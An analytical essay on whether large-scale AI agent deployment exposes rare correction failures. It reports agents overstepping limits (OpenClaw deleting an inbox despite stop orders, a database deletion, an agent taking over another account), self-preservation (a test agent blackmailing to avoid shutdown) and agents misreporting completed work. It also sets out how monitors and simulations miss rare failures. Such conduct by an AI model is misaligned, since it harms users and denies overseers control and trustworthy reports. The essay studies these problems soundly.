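# Whether large-scale deployment of AI agents turns rare correction failures into market signals

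## What a correction failure is and why scale might expose it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. In most agents, a language model writes text, including proposed commands, and an ordinary program gives the model instructions, carries out the commands and returns the results. This loop continues until the task ends. A correction is an authorised person's attempt to stop, override, restrict or modify an agent. A correction failure occurs when the agent does not comply, whatever the cause.

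A correction can be an order to halt mid-task or a standing restriction, such as a rule that the agent must ask before it deletes anything. The definition has no threshold of harm, but it excludes ordinary mistakes. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the British accountancy body ICAEW, includes a McDonald's trial of automated drive-through ordering that became known on social media for orders such as bacon-topped ice cream. Such an order is an ordinary mistake, but it would become a correction failure if the customer told the system to remove the bacon and the system left it on.

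Correction failures are a nuisance and sometimes an expense for customers, but people who worry about much more capable agents see them as a central danger, because an agent that nobody can stop may do irreversible harm. One hopeful argument is that companies will run so many agents that even a very rare correction failure will occur somewhere, cost somebody money and give the seller a reason to fix it while the stakes are still small. How reassuring this is depends partly on what kind of failure occurs.

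### Three causes that look the same from outside

An owner who types "stop" and sees the agent carry on can't tell why from that alone. There are at least three possible explanations.

One possibility is that the instruction never reached the model. The surrounding program decides when the model sees a new message and can hold it back. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps, has several settings for this. According to *Command queue*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, a message that arrives while the agent is working now goes into the current run by default, but the model sees it only after any running tools finish, just before its next decision. Under another setting, the message waits until the run is over. The queue holds 20 messages unless the user changes the limit, and one option for a full queue discards the oldest.

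The model may also have received the instruction and then lost or misread it. Every model has a context window, a limited span of text that must hold the conversation and any files and emails the agent has opened. When the window fills up, the program replaces older material with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares the process to the lossy compression of a JPEG image, only less predictable. If the summary leaves out "ask before deleting", the model continues its task with no record of the rule.

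The remaining possibility is that the model had the instruction, understood it and carried on regardless. A possible example comes from PocketOS, a company that makes car-rental software. ICAEW reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane, was watching when Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted a company database in nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them (git is a tool for tracking versions of code) and added that it had "violated every principle I was given". This answer is weak evidence that the agent knowingly disregarded the rule, because a model generates an explanation of its conduct after the fact, and the explanation may not match what happened at the time. The rule also concerns git commands, and the agent deleted a database, so the model may have had the rule but failed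 to apply it to this case, which would be a misreading rather than disregard.

Simulations can give cleaner cases, because the testers control what the model reads. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave an agent in a fictional company access to a manager's email. As ICAEW describes the test, the agent found a message about possibly shutting it down and evidence of the manager's affair, and settled on blackmail. The agent was trying to prevent a correction that nobody had yet issued, which is a more advanced form of the same failure.

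The causes matter because they call for different repairs, even though the customer may well be equally angry in all three cases. If a queue delays messages, the developer needs to change ordinary code. If compaction erases rules, the developer can store them where compaction does not affect them. An agent that understands an order and defies it needs a different model or different training. This last kind of failure bears most directly on fears about powerful agents.

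### The OpenClaw case of February 2026

Summer Yue is director of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had been using the AI agent OpenClaw to sort email. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account on 23 February, with a screenshot of the chat. Yue had told the agent to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. This had worked well on a small trial inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails.

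According to the times in the screenshot, Yue asked the agent what was going on at 6:00 in the evening. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout. One, which it labelled a "nuclear option", would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Another carried a note to keep looping until nothing old was left. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there.

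Two corrections failed that evening, probably for different reasons. The first was Yue's instruction to take no action without approval. Yue says the large inbox triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. This fits how such agents work, and Tom's Hardware adds that a rule in the agent's separate memory file would have survived. But the explanation is Yue's own reconstruction, and CoClaw, a site that reviewed the public record, points out that the available documents neither confirm compaction as the cause nor establish exactly how she had set up the agent.

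There is better evidence about the stop messages because the program's code is public. OpenClaw has an emergency stop that bypasses the model. If the user's whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list, the program aborts the run. Any other message goes to the model as ordinary text, to be read when its turn comes. The code change that followed, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that the earlier list held the command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The program ignored capitalization but otherwise required an exact match, so "STOP OPENCLAW" did not count, although "Stop" alone would have ended the run.

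So OpenClaw handled Yue's messages like ordinary ones, and what happened next depends on her settings. *streaming and queue mode*, a troubleshooting note by an OpenClaw user, describes a default under which the program held every incoming message until the current run had finished. If Yue had left that default in place, the model never received her orders while it was deleting, so it could not have disobeyed them. If she had changed it, the model may have read them and kept deleting. I give the first explanation more weight than the headline writers did, but the record does not settle which is correct.

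A quick code change lengthened the list to twenty phrases, among them "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the program ignore trailing punctuation. Its tests still specified that "do not do that" should not stop a run. By version 2026.2.24, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the list also included that phrase and stop words in nine other languages, so all three of Yue's wordings worked. The phrase must still be the entire message, so the program treats "stop, you are deleting my inbox" as ordinary text. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a user who wants to end a background process that the agent has started must ask the agent to kill it.

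Little of this detail reached the wider public. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the case in its incident monitor as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, with an AI-generated summary in which the agent "ignored her commands". The readers Tom's Hardware quoted mostly blamed Yue, who herself called it a rookie mistake. A prospective buyer could conclude that the agent was defiant or the user careless, when the most likely causes are the agent's lossy summary of its context and a short list of stop words.

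### The argument from market pressure

Eli Tyre set out the optimistic case in comments on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been debated. He predicted that AI agents would be very obedient, pursuing goals as longer tasks require but having no lasting goals of their own. Another commenter objected that he was reading too much into the weak agents of the day, which needed constant supervision. Tyre replied that he was basing his prediction on market pressure, not on current agents. He argued that failures of obedience greatly reduce what an agent is worth to a customer, so developers will either solve the problem or try very hard and "legibly fail".

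Tyre allowed that companies might fail, but he held that the failure would then be plain to see. A visible failure is useful because buyers and governments learn of the problem before they hand over anything important.

In a reply that dates from about 2025, since it treats ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.5 as current models, the commenter argued that disobedience lowers an agent's market value only if someone can detect it and it immediately costs the user money. Otherwise, the market may reward it. The commenter imagined an agent that works out how a bank's fraud-detection system operates and then commits fraud on its user's behalf without being asked. The user sees only that payments go through smoothly and is pleased, but the agent has learned the financial system's blind spots and could later use that knowledge for its own ends. The commenter also held that the models of the time were easy to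 check because they did not change between training runs, and that agents that kept learning after release would be harder to check.

Yue's inbox meets both conditions, because she saw the deletions as they happened and the loss was hers. The fraud example meets neither. It also shows why the cost must fall on the *user* in particular, since the bank that loses money did not buy the agent.

Scale offers an answer to the objection about detection. A tester who makes ten thousand attempts will probably miss a fault that appears once in a million tasks. In a product that handles a million tasks a day, the same fault will occur about once a day, and eventually someone paying attention will notice it. Scale does not answer the objection about cost, because adding customers who profit from an agent's disobedience does not produce more complaints.

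### Five links

Written out in full, the argument from scale to safety has five steps:

1. Correction failures occur in ordinary use.
2. Someone notices them, attributes them to the agent and makes them known.
3. Buyers respond, by leaving, paying less or demanding changes.
4. Developers repair the cause, and not merely the instance that drew attention.
5. The repair also holds in high-stakes situations, those in which a single correction failure could cause severe or irreversible harm.

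Each step depends on the one before it, so the process stops if any step fails. Buyers cannot react to failures that nobody reports. If buyers don't care about the failures, the developer has little reason to spend money on fixing them, and a developer who patches only the reported symptom leaves the cause in place. Even moderate doubt about each step adds up. If, for illustration, each of the five steps is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain is about 33 per cent likely (0.8⁵).

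A developer may act out of embarrassment, or because it expects to lose sales, before any customer leaves. OpenClaw's developers widened the stop list within about a day of Willison's post, while enthusiasm for the product was, according to Tom's Hardware, at a fever pitch. Publicity can thus sometimes prompt developers to act before they lose revenue, but someone still has to notice the failure.

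The last step has no such substitute, and it exposes a gap in Tyre's two outcomes. Market pressure might solve the problem or visibly fail to, but it might also solve only the part that customers see. Complaints would then stop, the agents would gain a reputation for obedience, and people would trust them with more important work because of repairs that nobody had tested on such work. A longer list of stop phrases helps someone whose inbox is disappearing, but it doesn't affect whether a model that has understood an order to stop will comply when the stakes are high.

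The process may not work for four kinds of failure, even if it works well for everyday faults. A unique failure arises from circumstances that occur together only once, so there are no earlier cases to learn from. A catastrophic failure does so much damage the first time that learning from it comes too late. A delayed failure causes harm that appears only long after the sale, when the buyer may already depend on the agent. Correlated failures affect many agents together because of a shared cause, such as the same model or update, so millions of deployments may provide only as much information as a few independent trials.

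## How many failures a small rate produces at scale

The first step in the argument, that correction failures occur in ordinary use, is largely a matter of arithmetic. If there are N occasions on which a failure could happen (the exposure) and each has a probability p of failure (the failure rate), the expected number of failures is N × p. For example, a rate of 1 in 100 over 500 occasions gives five expected failures.

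The chance of at least one failure takes another step. Each occasion passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the occasions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds on another, all N of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is small, the chance of at least one failure is very close to 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ, so it depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of failures. The chance is about 63 per cent when Np is 1 and about 95 per cent when Np is 3.

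Suppose, purely for illustration, that people run ten million agent sessions a day, that each session includes one correction, and that one correction in a million fails. On average, there would be ten failures a day, or 3,650 a year, and only about one day in 22,000 would pass without any. A developer who tested 10,000 such sessions before release would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

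The result is only as reliable as the assumed rate. At one failure in a billion corrections, the same product would have three or four failures a year. These could easily pass without comment if the reporting fraction (the share of failures that people notice, attribute to the agent and make known) is low.

### Which occasions belong in the count

Assuming that every session includes a correction is generous, because a session without one cannot produce a correction failure and so adds nothing to N.

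Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how often users interrupt an agent, and so how often it could fail to respond to correction. The paper examines turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. New users, with around ten sessions behind them, interrupted in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. At those rates, ten million turns would contain between 500,000 and 900,000 interruptions. One failure per million interruptions would then produce less than one expected failure, compared with ten at one failure per million turns.

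An interruption is only an opportunity for a correction failure. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common (32 per cent) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone. None of these reasons implies that the agent resisted.

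Corrections, and so the chances for one to fail, may grow more slowly than deployments if people correct good agents less often and supervise them less closely on the hardest work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also studied tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes through its tools, on its service for outside developers who build on Claude. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

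Standing restrictions, by contrast, raise the count because they apply at every step. Summer Yue told OpenClaw not to act without her approval, and it could break that rule with each command it issued. A long agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, so for this kind of correction, N can be far larger than the number of sessions.

The count shrinks most when only high-stakes situations are included. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, were irreversible. An irreversible action is not necessarily severe, since Anthropic's own example is sending an email to a customer, and the company could not tell which of the riskier actions were only simulations or tests. Multiplying the 0.8 per cent by the interruption rate would not give a valid share of "irreversible corrections", because the first figure is a share of single actions across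 many customers' products, the second is a share of turns in Claude Code, and people probably interrupt more readily when an action looks dangerous.

The number of high-stakes corrections is unknown, but a hypothetical figure shows why it matters. If there are ten such corrections a year and 1 per cent of them fail, the failure rate is ten thousand times the one in the earlier illustration, yet the expected count is only 0.1 failures a year. The average wait for the first failure is then ten years, however many routine sessions are run in the meantime. The chance of seeing no failure is 37 per cent over the first ten years and 13 per cent over the first twenty.

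The overall failure count would not reveal the problem either. If routine sessions produce about 3,650 failures a year, chance alone typically moves the yearly total up or down by about 60, the square root of 3,650. If agents failed all ten high-stakes corrections instead of 1 per cent of them, the total would rise by only about ten, well within that variation. People might still notice those ten failures because of the damage they did.

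The same failure rate therefore has very different consequences depending on how often the relevant situation arises:

| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 test occasions show at least one failure | Expected failures at ten million occasions a day | Average wait for a failure at ten occasions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 100,000 a day | 10 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 a day | 1,000 years |
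| 1 in a million | 1% | 10 a day | 100,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 1 every 100 days | 100 million years |

The lower rows of the last column are reassuring only to someone who already knows that the high-stakes failure rate is that low. At ten occasions a year, ordinary use would take a very long time to show this.

Safety engineers face a similar problem with emergency equipment, and they rate rarely used safeguards on a separate scale. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High* explains that under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers judge a safety function that operates no more than once a year by its probability of failing when needed. They judge a function in frequent or continuous use by its dangerous failures per hour. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, restricts its equations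 for failure on demand to rarely used functions and gives the example of a valve that must close. Ten demands a year would exceed the standard's limit for that category, but the same reasoning applies, because a year in which nobody needs the valve is no evidence that it will close.

### What a clean record rules out

A developer may be able to point to a long record without a single failure. How much reassurance this gives depends on the length of the record, and there is a simple way to work it out. Take n independent trials with no failures, and look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

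(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would have been even less likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a zero complication rate. The rule works for samples of more than about 30.

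The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But the limit falls slowly when high-stakes corrections are rare. At ten a year, thirty years without a failure would provide 300 trials and rule out only failure rates above 1 per cent. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on its monitoring of the coding agents it uses internally. Over tens of millions of runs, the monitoring produced no alerts of the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity. If n is ten million, a cautious reading of "tens of millions", the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10 million for events of the highest severity, or about one in 3.3 million runs. Moderate alerts occurred about once in 10,000 runs on the same reading, or once in 50,000 if there were fifty million runs.

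Even at a rate just under the limit of one in 3.3 million, a service with ten million runs a day would have about three of the most serious events daily. That would be consistent with OpenAI's record.

Even that limit rests on the strong assumptions that serious events are independent and that monitoring catches all of them. Copies of the same model may not fail independently, since they share its faults. If the monitoring catches only half of the serious events, the limit doubles to 6 in 10 million, and if it catches a tenth, the limit is ten times as high. A count of zero puts no limit on the rate of any kind of failure that the monitoring never catches. Medicine has the same difficulty, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long, before treating a count of zero as reassuring.

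Most coding runs probably offer no opportunity for an event of the highest severity. If only one run in a thousand did, only 10,000 runs would be relevant and the limit would be 3 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. An alert is also only a monitoring system's classification, so OpenAI's moderate alerts are not a count of correction failures, and some may have nothing to do with corrections.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance favours the rule of three, which gives a rough limit, even for side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. The guidance advises against calculating frequencies from voluntary reports, because they provide no sound denominator. However, the rule can make some side effects look more common than they are.

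### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong and ignores how close each trial came to going wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use that information.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a different output each time. For each test query, Jones and colleagues measure the chance that an output shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many outputs and counting the bad ones. In most of their experiments, they instead calculated the probability that the model gives one specific harmful output, which required less computation. A query that produces the behaviour once in 500 attempts would usually pass a single test, but its elicitation probability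 of 0.2 per cent makes it riskier than a query at 0.0001 per cent.

At scale, the riskiest queries matter most. In a deployment of n queries, the worst one will probably be about as risky as the level that only one query in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries can estimate the level that one in 100 or one in 1,000 exceeds, but it is unlikely to include a query from the riskiest one in 100,000.

To reach that level, Jones and colleagues extrapolate with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the one known as the Gumbel distribution. They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. In a Gumbel tail, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows an approximately straight line once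 one takes its logarithm:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to the point where S equals 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose, for example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 per cent. Extending a line through those two points gives about 4.6 per cent for the top query in 10,000 and about 13 per cent for the top query in 100,000. The developer therefore has a reason to expect a query with a probability of about 13 per cent after release, even though no test query came near that level.

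The chance that at least one output in the whole deployment shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the formula from the start of the section, with a separate probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was especially risky, because many small probabilities add up.

The first test of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method's predictions were too low 34 per cent of the time,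 compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence.

Another experiment comes closer to correction failures. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and asked models with those prompts multiple-choice questions about power, self-preservation and copying themselves elsewhere. One question might ask whether to make changes that would temporarily shut the model down. When no prompt in the test had pushed the probability of the bad answer above one half, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. Picking an answer from a list differs from defying an order, and Jones and colleagues caution that the answers might not match behaviour in more open-ended settings.

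For high-stakes corrections, the method's most important assumption is that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The method extrapolates from a few queries to many more of the same kind, not from sorting email to running a power station. A developer with no representative sample of high-stakes corrections therefore has no data to extrapolate from. Even within one kind of query, people may put a new model to new uses, and adversaries may adapt to it. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this directly would have been too expensive.

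### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can make test inputs more like those in deployment by testing on messages users have written. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write its own. Another model grades the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast rate for deployment. After release, OpenAI grades real replies in the same way and compares the two rates.

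The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. These forecasts were far more accurate than those by Jones and colleagues, but the task was easier because most of these behaviours were common enough to appear in the sample.

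The largest errors were roughly ten times the median. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce, rather than to changes in what users asked.

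Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior only about as well as simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The simulation was more useful where a developer most needs a warning, in the categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It gave the better forecast in 8 of those 11 categories.

The study tells us less about correction failures. Its categories include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, but not ignoring an order to stop. The main analysis excluded traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. The method also starts after the new model has received the conversation, including the user's latest message, so it cannot reveal a failure in which the surrounding program holds that message back, as may have happened with Yue's orders.

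Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other systems that change. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI used another model to simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge model was given a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. To achieve this, the simulating model needed a good deal of inside information, including the original session and the code as it stood at the time. Without that information, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6 per cent of the time.

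Outsiders have much less data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar simulation on about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents than for the rest. They also apply the rule of three in reverse to show that a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

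### How much can happen below the floor

OpenAI states that Deployment Simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at exactly that rate would happen 5,000 times a day:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 5,000

A failure could therefore occur almost 5,000 times a day, or about 1.8 million times a year, and still be too rare for the method to measure. This limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so several kinds could go unmeasured at once. Traffic can also exceed a billion messages a day. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, which would allow about 12,500 such failures daily. Use has grown since then, and CTV News reports that OpenAI's products have passed a billion active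 users.

The researchers can expect to find new kinds of failure only if they are more common than this. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would recognise a new kind once it appeared ten times in their audit of about 700,000 replies sampled from real traffic. If the samples were also independent and there were no more than ten new kinds to find, they could be 95 per cent confident of catching every new kind with a rate above about 0.003 per cent, or one in 35,000. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur more than 28,000 times.

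These figures are upper bounds, and the real numbers may be far lower. For ordinary faults, high numbers even support the optimistic argument, because a failure that happens thousands of times a day has thousands of chances to annoy someone. Rare catastrophes are harder to detect. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, so the company still relies on adversarial testing and targeted analysis for such risks. If a failure can occur on only ten occasions a year, a random sample of a million conversations will almost certainly include none of those occasions.

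## Which failures are noticed, attributed and reported

The second step in the argument, that people learn of correction failures, works as a series of filters. The expected number of public reports is

N × p × (share noticed) × (share attributed to the agent) × (share made public)

Each share applies only to the failures that passed the filter before it. Multiplied together, the three shares give the reporting fraction.

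Take the earlier illustration of ten failures a day, or 3,650 a year. Suppose that users notice 30 per cent of them, correctly blame the agent for half of those, and publish 2 per cent of the cases that remain:

3,650 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 11

The public would hear of about eleven failures a year, or 0.3 per cent of the total. If the reports arrived at random, about 40 per cent of months would pass without one. At a failure rate of one in a billion, the same shares would produce one public report roughly every 90 years.

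These shares are invented, and an outsider who sees only the eleven reports can't work them out. Eleven reports could come from 3,650 failures if 0.3 per cent are reported, or from 37 failures if 30 per cent are reported.

The filters also change the proportions of different kinds of failure that the public sees. Suppose that 50 of the 3,650 failures delete somebody's data and one in five of those becomes public, while only one in 3,600 of the others does. The public would see ten deletions and one other failure. People might conclude that disobedient agents mostly delete data, although deletions made up less than 1.5 per cent of the failures.

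### What users notice

Some of the best evidence on what users notice comes from coding agents, because some developers publish full logs of their sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 such sessions. A language model searched each log for places where the developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed claims that the log did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

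In 38 per cent of the episodes, roughly 6,200 or three for every ten sessions, the coding agent had broken one of the developer's explicit constraints. Some of these constraints were closer to preferences, such as a request to reuse an existing to-do list, but others were plainly corrections in the sense used here, such as an order to mark tasks as done only after the developer approved them. Even if every session contained a thousand chances to break a constraint, the failure rate would be about 3 in 10,000, far above the one in a million used in the illustration.

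In about 90 per cent of all the episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Tang and colleagues found just 11 episodes, or 0.07 per cent, with system damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it could do without permission, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation.

Developers had noticed the failure in all of these episodes, because the study counts only what they objected to in writing. It misses unwanted edits that developers undid without comment or never spotted. It therefore can't measure the share of failures that developers notice, but it gives a reason to think that share may be well below 100 per cent. In 23 per cent of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In more than a quarter of those, about 1,000 episodes, the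 agent had broken a constraint and reported meeting it. The developers in these cases found out, but others presumably believed similar false reports.

Researchers can look for unnoticed failures by comparing a project's files before and after an agent works on them. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, using tasks drawn from 115 real software projects. They gave agents simple jobs, such as moving a function into another file, and recorded everything that changed outside the job. The agent OpenHands, running on GPT-5, failed to meet the goal in 8.5 per cent of the file-management tasks but deleted files it had not been asked to delete in 16.5 per cent. Some of the runs that achieved the goal must therefore have included an unrequested deletion, which a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed.

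In most of these oversteps, the agent exceeded its task without defying an order, which is not a correction failure. The models are also older than those now in use, and the rates varied widely between agents. But a breach of a standing restriction can go unnoticed in the same way when the agent finishes its task.

Overall satisfaction is a poor guide to obedience for the same reason. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions that supplied part of the data for Tang and colleagues, reports that 87.5 per cent of sessions received a success rating of 50 or more. The researchers take this to mean that the agents generally did what users wanted. Yet users in the same dataset pushed back against the agent's output in 41 per cent of turns. A company that asked only whether the session had gone well would miss most of this pushback.

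Some agent developers look for misbehaviour directly, but they may start from complaints. *Wink* (2026) describes a coding tool with "Like" and "Dislike" buttons, whose makers reviewed the disliked sessions to find the most common problems. This is a sensible way to find what annoys users, but it misses cases where an agent broke a rule and got a "Like" for the result.

### Blaming the agent

Once a user has noticed a problem, knowing that the agent was responsible may be enough for a market signal, but a repair also requires some idea of why the agent failed. Even a complete log often doesn't show this. Tang and colleagues used a language model to assign a cause to each episode, and could not determine one in 27 per cent of cases. They attributed 36 per cent to an agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and 4 per cent to lost context, the explanation Summer Yue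 gave for her deleted email. The larger category includes cases that fit no other explanation, and the model's classifications matched the experts' judgment only 72 per cent of the time.

A failure is easiest to attribute to an agent when nothing else was acting on the system. In a large company, many people and programs may change the same system within an hour, and the company controls the logs. For example, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate a computing environment at Amazon's cloud business, which caused a 13-hour outage. The full details are not public, and the AI Incident Database, a public archive built mainly on news stories, lists Kiro only as "reportedly implicated". Outsiders can't check whether anyone had told Kiro to leave the environment alone, so they can't say whether this was a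 correction failure.

Users may also blame themselves, as Yue did. Someone less confident in their technical skill would probably be quicker to assume they had set the agent up wrongly.

### Counting what people post

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has tried to count the cases that reach the public. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also included "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an agent openly acts against its user's intentions, or hides something without any clear conflict of goals.

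The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded 94.6 per cent of them and left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these transcripts, but they were posts that might contain one. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. The researchers instructed it to be conservative and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

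Most of the 698 incidents were near the threshold, with 516 scoring exactly 5 and only 30 scoring 7 or higher. A score of 5 means that the post has a transcript or screenshot and that scheming is a more likely explanation than a mundane one, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.70 between the two experts. The model therefore applied the rubric about as well as a person would, although neither the model nor the experts could be sure that a screenshot was genuine.

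Publicity was very uneven. The incident with Yue's inbox accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, about one in eight, while the next most discussed incident accounted for 11. Yue works on AI safety at a famous company, and her story was funny. The same problem might have produced one post or none if it had happened to someone with no followers.

The researchers give several reasons why most cases probably never appear on X. Many users don't bother to post, professional developers may have to keep their work confidential, and people with less technical knowledge may not recognise that anything unusual happened. Technology workers are also overrepresented on X, so failures in schools, hospitals or government offices are less likely to appear there.

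### How many were correction failures

Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not give a total for correction failures, and readers can't calculate one from their categories. Some of the incidents are clearly correction failures. One agent ignored repeated orders to stop and used its user's email address to sign up for another service instead of fetching a verification code. An agent whose operator had revoked its access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting. Google's Gemini, while restricted to planning, reportedly started another agent that had permission to change files.

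Other incidents did not involve correction. Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months assuring a user that human teams were reviewing the user's edits to an online encyclopedia, when no such process existed. This was a serious deception, but nobody had told Grok to stop. The 698 incidents are therefore not a count of correction failures. They are not an upper limit either, because the scoring was designed to exclude failures with mundane causes, such as a correction stuck in a message queue.

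### Why a rising count is not a rising failure rate

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. People were posting more cases with credible evidence, and the slower growth of the other two groups makes it less likely that they were simply talking more about misbehaving AI.

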